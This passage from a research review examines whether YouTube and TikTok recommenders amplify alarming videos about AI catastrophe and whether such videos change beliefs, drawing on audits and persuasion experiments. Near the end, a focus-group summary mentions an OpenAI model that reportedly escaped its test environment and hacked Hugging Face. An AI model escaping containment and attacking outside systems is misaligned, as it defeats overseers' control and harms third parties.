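| Climate change | 6 | Less than 1 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 16 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 92 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 640 |

Politics soon made up 60% to 80% of the feed and stayed at that level. Cooking displaced the other topics, although flat-earth videos persisted for several days. When accounts started with both cooking and contentious videos, cooking dominated from the beginning, even for the accounts interested in politics.

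TikTok may have been suppressing topics prone to misinformation. If so, it was suppressing more than false claims, because half of the climate accounts had watched videos that called for action on climate change, and they were also recommended almost no climate videos. Popularity alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since hashtags for vaccines and US politics were about equally popular. But hashtag counts are a crude measure of how many new and engaging videos TikTok had.

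Accounts that watched one side of a political argument kept getting mostly that side, with no drift. Four other accounts watched both sides of US politics, and their feeds contained far more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. If the researchers' scale is linear, the left-leaning share of the political videos rose from about 85% to 90%. This left lean is the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues found before the 2024 election. Pecher and colleagues ran these four accounts in January 2026 and think current events may have contributed. The sample is too small to show that TikTok's recommendations had shifted to the left.

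### Why the findings conflict

One possible reason is that YouTube changed its recommender after Tufekci described it and before most researchers tested it. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend less borderline content, and it later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by 50% to 70%. Chen and colleagues pointed out that nobody outside YouTube had verified this with records of what people watched, but they cited simulations in which recommendations of problematic videos became rarer over this period.

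But the changes can't fully explain why the studies disagree. The panel of 309,813 Americans covered three years before the announcement, and far-right viewing didn't increase within sessions. Ribeiro and colleagues collected recommendations after the announcement and could still reach alt-right channels. No one can now test YouTube as it was in 2017, so this part of the dispute may never be settled.

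The studies also differ in who chose the videos and what the researchers compared:

| Study | Who or what chose the videos | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | A simulated viewer clicking at random | Different starting channels |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing panel | Real viewers | Early and late in a session |
| Chen and colleagues | Real viewers | Subscribers and non-subscribers |
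| Haroon and colleagues | Sock puppets following suggestions | Early and late on a trail |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, counterfactual bots | Bots following fixed rules | The same person's own choices |
| Brown and colleagues | Real viewers, choosing freely or by rule | Free choice and fixed rules |

A sock puppet that accepts every suggestion shows where YouTube would take a passive viewer. Real people ignore most suggestions, and Chen and colleagues found that viewers of ordinary videos hardly ever followed one to an alternative or extremist video. So problematic suggestions can become more common as a sock puppet follows recommendations, even if few people watch the suggested videos.

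The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that far-right videos make up 40% of what a devoted viewer picks for himself, 20% of what YouTube recommends to him, and 1% of what it recommends to a new account. The share in his recommendations is half the share in his own choices but 20 times the share in the new account's recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to compare recommendations with viewers' own choices. Their results support the claim that YouTube didn't make heavy viewers more extreme than they already were, but not the claim that it treated far-right videos like any others.

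Researchers disagree about what counts as extreme. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for about a fifth of the time that Chen and colleagues' participants spent on alternative videos, while Ribeiro and colleagues placed him in the mildest of their three groups. Haroon and colleagues' lists of problematic channels include socialist and religious conservative ones. An audit could therefore count a Rogan interview and a socialist podcast as videos from two problematic channels, even if most people would call neither video extremist.

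Audits disagree most about which way recommendations lean politically, if they lean at all. Studies by Haroon and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues found that YouTube leaned right. But Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers behind the 323 TikTok experiments, said that his team's earlier audit of YouTube had found a left-leaning bias, according to PsyPost's *TikTok’s algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race*. The results may differ partly because the studies scored videos differently. Haroon and colleagues judged a video's slant by which politicians and pundits the people who shared it followed on Twitter, while Brown and colleagues judged it by the kind of Reddit forum where people posted similar videos.

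### What could carry over to AI-risk videos

The finding most likely to apply to AI-risk videos is that watching a video leads to recommendations for similar ones. Researchers have seen this with real users, scripted accounts and accounts run by language models, on YouTube and TikTok, for subjects as different as Minecraft and white nationalism. Someone who watches an AI-risk video on YouTube would probably see related suggestions beside it. These would probably fade after a few dozen videos on other subjects, but last longer on the home page.

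It is much harder to predict how long the interest will last on TikTok. AI-risk videos might fill the feed, as US politics did, or almost vanish, as climate change did. A small supply of videos is one reason to expect something closer to climate change, since AI-risk videos drew only about 2% of the views in Hall's sample of AI videos. But TikTok may treat the topic as politics, because much of the public discussion of AI catastrophe in September 2026 was political news, with a president and a senator taking sides.

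Viewing of AI-risk videos may be concentrated in a small group, as extremist viewing was. A few people probably watch every long interview with an AI researcher, while most see one such video a year or none. However, the most popular AI-risk videos seem to reach people differently. In Chen and colleagues' data, about 47% of views of extremist videos followed a page outside YouTube. For the AI 2027 film, the figure was only about 4%. Some of that gap comes from measurement, because Chen and colleagues' method gave 41% even for ordinary channels. Still, the film succeeded without an existing base of subscribers, so the reassuring finding that viewers mostly seek out extremist channels themselves may not apply to it.

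The audits' finding of no general push toward extremes may not hold for videos about AI risk. In 2019 YouTube set out to recommend less borderline content, which may be why later audits found so little of it. That change probably doesn't affect most AI-risk videos.

The existing measures also couldn't detect a push toward more alarming videos about AI. They rate videos from left to right, so a film about superintelligence killing everyone might score near the center. A feed could go from chatbot tutorials to warnings that humanity will go extinct within the decade, and these measures would show no drift. Lists of extreme channels wouldn't help much, since a science channel may publish one sponsored video about AI risk among hundreds about other things. To detect the push, researchers would have to score each video on how likely, imminent and unavoidable it makes catastrophe seem.

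## What audits have found about frightening and distressing videos

Far fewer researchers have audited recommenders for emotion than for political slant. The most thorough audit of emotion on YouTube tested for anger, grievance and general negativity, but not fear.

### Sock puppets with emotional preferences

For *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) ran 560 sock puppets, each logged in to its own Google account. Each started from a random video or one about news, fitness or gaming. Software scored the transcripts of the 20 suggestions in Up Next, picked the video that best matched the account's assigned preference, and added it to the watch history. It repeated this for about 100 videos.

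Five groups of accounts each chose videos according to a different emotional preference. A program called LIWC counted words associated with anger or sadness to measure anger and grievance, and pronouns such as "we" and "they" to measure group identity. A second program, VADER, scored how negative or positive the language was. A sixth group chose videos whose transcripts had the most letter h's, a deliberately meaningless preference, and a control group chose at random.

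The table shows how much higher each group's suggestions scored on its own preference than the control group's did. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Preference | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 138% | 271% | 116% | 90% |
| Grievance | 60% (n.s.) | 163% | 148% | 61% (n.s.) |
| Group identity | 84% | 74% | 65% | 55% |
| Negative language | 77% | 46% | 55% | 24% (n.s.) |
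| Positive language | 49% | 41% | 4% (n.s.) | 46% |
| Letter h | 32% (n.s.) | 27% (n.s.) | 25% (n.s.) | 20% |

Accounts that chose angry videos clearly got angrier suggestions, and accounts that chose positive videos usually got more positive ones, although Habib and Nithyanand write that there was little or no reinforcement of positivity in news and fitness. Percentages exaggerate the difference between emotions, because a few extra angry words can double a score that starts near zero. Measured in standard deviations, which allow for this, the effect from a random start was 0.53 for positive language, 0.48 for both anger and the letter h, and 0.30 for negative language.

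The result for the letter h most likely arises because YouTube suggests similar videos, often from the same channels, and people who make similar videos use similar words. YouTube presumably doesn't select for the letter itself. Some of the reinforcement of anger may have the same cause. An account that picks the angriest fitness video might choose one about a feud between two trainers, and then get more videos about the feud. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge that YouTube could be responding to a topic or creator rather than to the emotion.

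The gap between the emotional accounts and the control group widened as they watched more videos. It widened fastest for positive language, and the growth for negative language wasn't statistically significant. Angrier videos appeared slightly higher in the list, but anger accounted for less than 1% of the variation in position.

### The current video mattered more than the account's history

Habib and Nithyanand found that personalization mostly weakened these effects, although they had expected it to strengthen them. They requested Up Next suggestions for the same videos without logging in, so that YouTube could base its suggestions only on the current video. For accounts that preferred anger, the personalized suggestions scored 6% to 9% lower than the logged-out ones. In news, however, personalization raised grievance by 12% and negative language by 4%.

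The researchers also collected the suggestions shown beside the same set of videos for every account, which isolates the effect of watch history. Beside news videos, the accounts that preferred anger got suggestions with anger scores 14% higher than the control group's, compared with 138% higher beside the videos they had chosen. The increases beside gaming and random videos were smaller and not statistically significant. Positive accounts got suggestions that were 13% more positive beside random videos.

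The control accounts are the best test of whether YouTube favors negative emotion for its own sake, because they gave it no emotional preference to follow. Their suggestions still became angrier and more negative over time beside the random videos in the fixed set, but not beside the news or gaming videos. This is some evidence that YouTube promotes negative emotion unprompted, but the effect appeared with only one of the three kinds of video. The scores also measured anger and negativity, which are imperfect substitutes for fear, since a quiet warning about human extinction might contain hardly any angry words.

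### Self-harm, guns and distrust

Other auditors have chosen a distressing subject and counted how often it appeared. In a 2023 investigation of TikTok, Amnesty International used accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Within 20 minutes of an account signaling an interest in mental health, more than half the videos in its For You feed related to mental health struggles. The project used more than 30 automated accounts set in Kenya and the United States, according to EDRi's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people*.

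For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher repeated the test by hand with three accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France, watching any post about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Depressive videos became common in less than an hour. Within three to four hours, the accounts had received videos that romanticized suicide or in which young people said they intended to end their lives.

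Watching one kind of video twice and skipping all others is a very clear signal, and TikTok responds to such signals on cheerful subjects too. When Kaplan and colleagues trained TikTok accounts on cooking, 44.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking. Amnesty's "more than half" for mental health content is not much higher, although the two tests weren't designed to match. So Amnesty's result doesn't show that TikTok recommends mental health content more readily than cooking videos.

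The change within the subject is more worrying, because the French accounts signaled an interest in sadness and ended up with videos about suicide, while cooking has no equivalent extreme. The researcher's rule of watching mental health videos twice probably contributed, since it would have covered videos about suicide. But a depressed teenager might behave in much the same way, and the harm wouldn't depend on whether TikTok treats sadness differently from cooking.

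*YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings*, a report by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, tested whether YouTube recommended violent material. Researchers set up four accounts as boys who liked video games, two at each of two ages. Each account watched at least 100 gaming videos, and the researchers then logged its YouTube home page throughout November 2022. At each age, one account watched some of the recommended videos and the other watched none.

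| Account | Firearms videos recommended in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Age 9, watched recommendations | 382 |
| Age 9, watched none | 34 |
| Age 14, watched recommendations | 1,325 |
| Age 14, watched none | 172 |

Watching recommended videos was associated with an 11-fold increase for the nine-year-olds and an almost 8-fold increase for the 14-year-olds. But each figure comes from a single account, and the counts include repeats. YouTube recommended one video, of a rifle fired at a replica skull, 22 times to the same account. Without the total number of recommendations, readers also can't calculate what share of all recommendations these videos made up. If the researchers chose to watch many gun videos, YouTube may have recommended more of them for that reason.

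The accounts that watched no recommendations better show what YouTube recommends unprompted. The older boy's account still got nearly six firearms videos a day, but it had been trained mainly on games in which players shoot people, such as Grand Theft Auto and Halo. The younger boy's account, trained on games including Roblox and Lego Star Wars, got about one a day. A comparison with accounts for boys who had watched football or cartoons would have shown whether gaming affected the recommendations.

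Material can also be rare in most feeds but common for people who look for it. The University of Michigan's *Conspiracy content drives anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok, YouTube* (2025) describes a study of 26,783 posts about conspiracies, finance and wellness. About 45% of the conspiracy posts expressed distrust of institutions such as the media or health care, compared with 4% of the finance posts and 1% of the wellness posts. In a typical For You feed, the figure was under 1%.

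Videos about AI catastrophe could follow the same pattern, since they too appeal to a minority and often accuse powerful companies of recklessness, although distrust isn't the same as fear. The 45% figure doesn't measure what TikTok recommends to conspiracy enthusiasts, because the researchers got the posts from TikTok's research interface. *Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025) explains that they chose conspiracies as a likely upper bound. Partly because most commenters agreed with the posts, they infer that interested users will be recommended more of them.

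### Does the "Not Interested" button work?

Viewers frightened by a video may not want to see more like it. In a late 2024 poll for Amnesty International of 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25, 69% said they had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five reported succeeding.

Kaplan and colleagues, two of whom had helped with Amnesty's automated tests, examined TikTok's controls directly. They invented a way to clone an account by replaying its viewing record to TikTok from another account. This let them give several accounts the same viewing history and change only what each did next.

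In a first test, clones of an account trained on cooking videos each scrolled through 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an untrained account. The button worked even though these clones watched each cooking video before marking it. The button is hard to find because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

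The larger experiment tested what happened when an account that had rejected a topic for 200 videos began watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account then got significantly more of the topic than a clone that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Share of feed after training | Share for an untrained account | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
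| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), a July report on the study, said negative feedback works only temporarily unless a user keeps giving it. The experiment did not establish this, because no account simply stopped giving negative feedback. The accounts where the topic returned had gone back to watching videos about it in full, which TikTok's system could reasonably have treated as renewed interest.

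If someone can't look away from frightening videos, TikTok can still treat a night of anxious viewing as renewed interest, even if they rejected the subject the day before. Real users may also have less success getting rid of a topic than the clones, which rejected every video on it. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test any frightening subjects, so nobody knows whether a topic like AI catastrophe would return as readily as cooking or as rarely as sports betting.

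*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the service were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date, so TikTok's behavior may not stay the same for long.

### Evidence from headlines and text feeds

The main reason to expect recommenders to favor fear is that they reward attention, and bad news attracts it. Habib and Nithyanand cite a 2023 paper by Robertson and colleagues about the news site Upworthy, which had shown its readers different headlines for the same story at random. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. But when the researchers separated emotions, words expressing sadness increased clicks, while words expressing fear slightly reduced them.

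The best evidence that a ranking system amplifies anxiety comes from Twitter, where most posts are text. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 Americans and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets in a shuffled order, without being told which feed each tweet came from. Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalyzed the data.

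The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, as well as more anxiety (0.23) and more sadness (0.22). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones and more anxious than about 59%. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less anxious, since Twitter wants people to come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported more anger, anxiety and sadness.

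People did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility toward political opponents, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. This suggests that the algorithm was exploiting reactions people didn't endorse on reflection.

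Applying these figures to YouTube would be a mistake. Twitter's algorithm predicted replies and retweets, which outrage provokes, whereas YouTube also predicts how viewers will rate a video in a survey. A tweet takes seconds to read, but a viewer has to tolerate a frightening video for much longer. Even on Twitter, anger rose twice as much as anxiety.

### Recommendations that drift away from alarm

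A large audit of YouTube Shorts found movement in the opposite direction. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) opened thousands of Shorts in browsers with no history and scrolled through the next 50 recommendations from each. The starting videos covered territorial disputes in the South China Sea, Taiwan's 2024 election, or general subjects. GPT-4o labeled the emotion in each of the 685,842 videos collected as joy, sadness, anger, fear or neutral.

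Relevance to the original political topic was close to zero by the first recommendation, whether the browser's watch time was three seconds or a minute. Joyful videos became more common, while anger and fear declined.

Some of that decline was inevitable, because a feed that starts with a naval standoff will become more cheerful when it moves to almost anything else. The general videos are a fairer test, and their mix of emotions stayed roughly stable, with joy and neutrality common from the start. The emotion labels were also rough, since GPT-4o matched human labels only 61.5% and 72.4% of the time on two standard sets of text. Still, a strong built-in bias toward fear in Shorts should have appeared in a collection this large.

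Longer videos show less of a pattern. In *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) followed recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and found that anger declined in both long videos and Shorts. Fear had no clear trend in either, and surprise increased in the long videos. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because Cakmak and Agarwal worked on both studies.

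For his master's thesis, *Not Content*, Tomkins (2024) let YouTube's autoplay run on three simulated accounts, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no history. The videos' topics changed erratically, with little sign of a steady progression toward extremes. Tomkins noticed that sensational videos kept turning up, and he argues that a system built to retain viewers favors them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the thesis doesn't establish it, because it used only three accounts and didn't measure how sensational YouTube is in general.

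These results are compatible with those of Habib and Nithyanand, whose accounts looked for the angriest video in each list and got angrier recommendations. The browsers that Cakmak and colleagues used instead watched whatever came next for a fixed time, and were gradually shown more entertainment. YouTube seems to recommend more videos with a given emotion to viewers who seek it out, but not to steer indifferent viewers toward it. Up Next and Shorts may also work differently.

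### Does fear have an advantage of its own?

The evidence that video recommenders favor videos because they are frightening is weak. No audit has given matched accounts an equal interest in frightening and calm videos on one subject and then checked which kind YouTube or TikTok recommended more. *AutoLike* (2025) describes software that learns which actions steer a feed toward a chosen topic and sentiment, such as sad videos about mental health. Researchers could use similar software to test whether steering a feed toward frightening videos takes fewer actions than steering it toward calm ones.

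There is a much stronger case that recommenders supply more of whatever a viewer has lingered on, and this could be enough to fill a feed with frightening videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the AI videos a woman is offered are alarming, and that she finishes 60% of those but only 40% of the calm ones. If the recommender then selects videos in proportion to what she finished, the alarming share rises to 14% (0.06 ÷ 0.42), and after another round to 20%. The same rule would have lowered the alarming share to 7% after the first round if she had finished 40% of the alarming videos and 60% of the calm ones.

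The outcome therefore depends on whether people keep watching frightening videos about AI or swipe past them. YouTube and TikTok could answer that from their own records, but the Upworthy result is a reason not to assume that people keep watching.

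## Whether watching such videos changes beliefs

A recommender could fill someone's feed with AI-risk videos without changing that person's mind. The videos' influence on public opinion depends on their persuasion effect, the change in belief that a message causes, measured against people who didn't receive it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring this effect for AI-risk videos on YouTube or TikTok. The closest evidence comes from studies that altered people's feeds and measured their political attitudes, and from studies that showed people warnings about AI and measured their beliefs afterward.

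### Experiments that change the feed

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of real YouTube recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned people to get either balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, or slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. An average session lasted 23 minutes, and people answered questions roughly a week before the session and again right after it.

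The slanted lists changed what people watched, but nearly all their effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted lists moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

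One explanation is that slanted lists changed people's viewing only slightly. They raised the share of like-minded videos people chose by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video more per liberal and half a video more per conservative.

The opening video had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This comparison is probably more relevant to AI catastrophe, because a recommender that shows someone their first AI-risk video introduces a subject, whereas the slanted lists only adjusted the balance within a familiar debate. Liu and colleagues also note that opinions may be easier to move on less prominent issues, and only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues.

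In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered posts in their real feeds for a week. For some users it pushed down posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and for others it added such posts. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but those effects had disappeared when people were surveyed a day after the experiment.

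The change was measurable within a week, but it followed heavy exposure. The extension added about 11 posts a day to the feeds of people who saw an average of 158, or roughly 7%. If one recommended video in a thousand is about AI risk, as in the rough calculation from Hall's data, most viewers see a far smaller share than that.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which also found the largest effects. In the summer of 2023, 4,965 American users agreed to be randomly assigned to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those in this group who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely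 to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. The two groups may also differ in personality, since they had chosen different feeds before the experiment. But if the explanation is right, turning recommendations off can have no measurable effect even when recommendations created the interest. The AI 2027 film brought its channel about 197,000 subscribers, and many of them would presumably keep watching it if YouTube stopped recommending AI-risk videos.

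The algorithm didn't change which party people identified with. A summary of the research from the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than views on current issues. Beliefs about AI catastrophe are probably closer to views on current issues for now, since few people have built an identity around them.

### When small effects add up

A short experiment can miss a change that builds up slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of watching AI-risk videos raises a viewer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect only shifts of at least about 2% to 4% of their scale, so a one-month experiment with similar precision would probably miss this change.

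If she keeps watching and a tenth of the accumulated change fades each month, her estimate will be 3.6 points higher after a year. The increase will eventually level off at 5 points (0.5 ÷ 0.1), where each month's gain equals that month's loss. If half the change fades each month, the increase will never exceed 1 point (0.5 ÷ 0.5). The rate of fading therefore matters as much as the size of the first effect, but a test after the first month would show the same 0.5 points in both cases. None of the three teams followed people long enough after the experiment to measure how quickly the effect fades.

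The best-known theory of slow media effects is cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s. He proposed that repeated exposure shifts people's sense of what is normal. Television shows far more violent crime than most people encounter, and Gerbner's team found that heavy viewers thought violence was more common, and trusted other people less, than light viewers did. On this theory, someone who watches AI-risk videos every week for years might come to think it normal for scientists to expect human extinction, even if no single video persuaded them of anything.

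The evidence for cultivation is extensive but weak. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan reviewed two decades of studies in 1997 and found an average correlation of about 0.09 between television viewing and the predicted beliefs. Viewing would then account for less than 1% of the variation in those beliefs (0.09² is about 0.008). Most of the studies were surveys, so they have the same problem as comparisons between heavy and light viewers of AI videos: frightened people may stay home and watch more television.

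Gerbner was also writing about a time when most Americans watched the same few channels. Recommenders give each viewer a different selection, so cultivation could be strong among people whose feeds are full of AI-risk videos and absent among everyone else. Most people have probably had their longest exposure to the idea of AI catastrophe through fiction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help audiences imagine losing control of AI but leave many thinking it is fantasy.

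### What warnings about AI do to beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence that warnings about AI catastrophe change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

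Reading the warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect seems real but modest, and its size depends on how researchers ask the question. People who read the warnings remained more concerned about present harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe.

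Other researchers have mostly compared the same people's answers before and after a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested news articles and videos in December 2022 and again in April 2023. An informal poll in 2024 tested written arguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave some participants a packet of articles about the dangers of AI, mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all.

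| Study | Participants | Control group | Change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Yes | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch people | No | Average estimate of extinction risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 Americans | No | Average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points |
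| Informal poll, 2024 | About 570 Americans | One irrelevant argument, but no untreated group | Average estimate rose by 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | No | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 people who read the alarming packet | No untreated group | More negative view of AI's effect on society, unclear effect on fear of losing control |

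None of these researchers measured beliefs again later. People reported all the changes in the table within minutes or hours of the warning.

The tests without a control group probably exaggerate the effect. Someone who names likely causes of human extinction, watches a clip about AI, and is then asked again can easily guess what the researchers are hoping for. People also give different answers when they're asked twice. In the 2024 poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15% lowered them, and 65% gave the same answer. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy about AI's contribution to music production. It was among the least effective at raising estimates of catastrophe, but two serious arguments did worse, and participants rated the decoy the third most compelling.

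Responses to that poll also depended heavily on how the arguments were presented. When an early version listed counterarguments below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. AI-risk videos seldom include a rebuttal, but the next recommended video might be one.

The Existential Risk Observatory has the only results in the table for video specifically. In its first test, videos raised awareness more than articles did, by a statistically significant margin. But the videos and articles came from different outlets and featured different people, so the format may not explain the difference. Only 50 people saw each item, which makes any ranking of individual clips unreliable. Participants said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. In the second test, items from outlets that people trusted generally did more to bring AI to mind as a possible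 cause of extinction. A CNN segment may therefore be more persuasive than an equally alarming video from an unfamiliar creator.

The Harvard audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk and was one of the two researchers. Another 40 people answered the survey before the talk but not after it. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high.

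At the event, newcomers' estimates rose more than everyone else's. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. The average rose by 3 points among people who had heard a great deal, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. These groups are small, but the pattern is plausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that AI experts who read material about AI safety became slightly more concerned, by too little to rule out chance. If newcomers change most, recommending a first AI-risk video to a newcomer affects belief much more than recommending a hundredth to an enthusiast.

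In the experiment with alarming articles, people's view of AI's overall effect on society became more negative, which was the clearest change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after participants read the articles, always in the same order, so some of that fall could come from the questions. The same problem affects the inconclusive result on losing control of AI, the outcome closest to catastrophe.

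Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces even more impressive results, but it is weaker evidence. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned after about three minutes with educational material. Wilson had no earlier answers from them for comparison.

All these tests also made people read or watch something they might have skipped. People who choose to watch an AI-risk video on YouTube may already agree with it, which leaves less room for change, or they may be unusually open to persuasion. Researchers would learn more than they have from any existing experiment if they offered people AI-risk videos among other recommendations, let them choose, and questioned them again a month later. Such an experiment is already feasible. The registration for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment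 scheduled for June 2026, describes randomly assigning people to one of three video conditions, but its main outcomes concern jobs, incomes and economic policy.

### Fear, efficacy and action

People can become more afraid of something and still do nothing about it. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation in 1992, called the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who receive a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it scares them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether anything would work against the threat and whether they could do it themselves. People who see a workable response try to control the danger by acting, and the rest try to control their fear, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

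If the model is right, avoidance should be common with AI catastrophe, because the threat is extreme and few viewers know of anything useful they could do. Research on other threats supports only part of the model. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed 127 papers on fear appeals and found that frightening messages worked better when they included advice on how to respond. Messages without advice still had some effect in the intended direction, and the reviewers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

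A controlled experiment on AI risk with 1,200 Americans found a similar pattern. Fearful messages raised people's sense of danger the most, while hopeful ones did more to increase support for regulation, partly by convincing people that it would work. This fits the model. The fearful messages also made people more likely to say they would look for information and talk about the subject rather than avoid it, though they may not have followed through.

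The strongest argument that people avoid thinking about AI catastrophe comes from campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and that this is one reason warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. As evidence, it cites Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low even after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement about the risk in 2023. But low search interest could equally mean that people had heard enough from the news or didn't find the statement important. If most people avoided the subject, it would also be hard to explain why a film about it got 8.9 million views.

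The paper also describes a test of 18 messages about AI with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test aimed to find out which messages would get them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Of six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

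The test provides good evidence that extinction is a poor opening line for a campaign, but almost none about whether the messages change beliefs. It had no control group and didn't measure whether people thought catastrophe was likely, before or after reading the messages. A message could come last in every comparison and still convince some of the people who read it. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one could shift the theme's average, as a single unpopular message did for mental health.

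A warning about catastrophe may also be more persuasive when it follows a discussion of present problems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals rated messages as they heard them. The narrative that worked with both groups began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and finally to catastrophe. It also argued for safety guardrails, so listeners heard about a remedy along with the threat. Focus groups are small and can't show whether anyone's opinion changed, but the result suggests that a video about jobs that ends with extinction might persuade more people than a video only about AI risk. An audit limited to AI-risk videos would miss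 such videos.

### How much could recommendations move national opinion?

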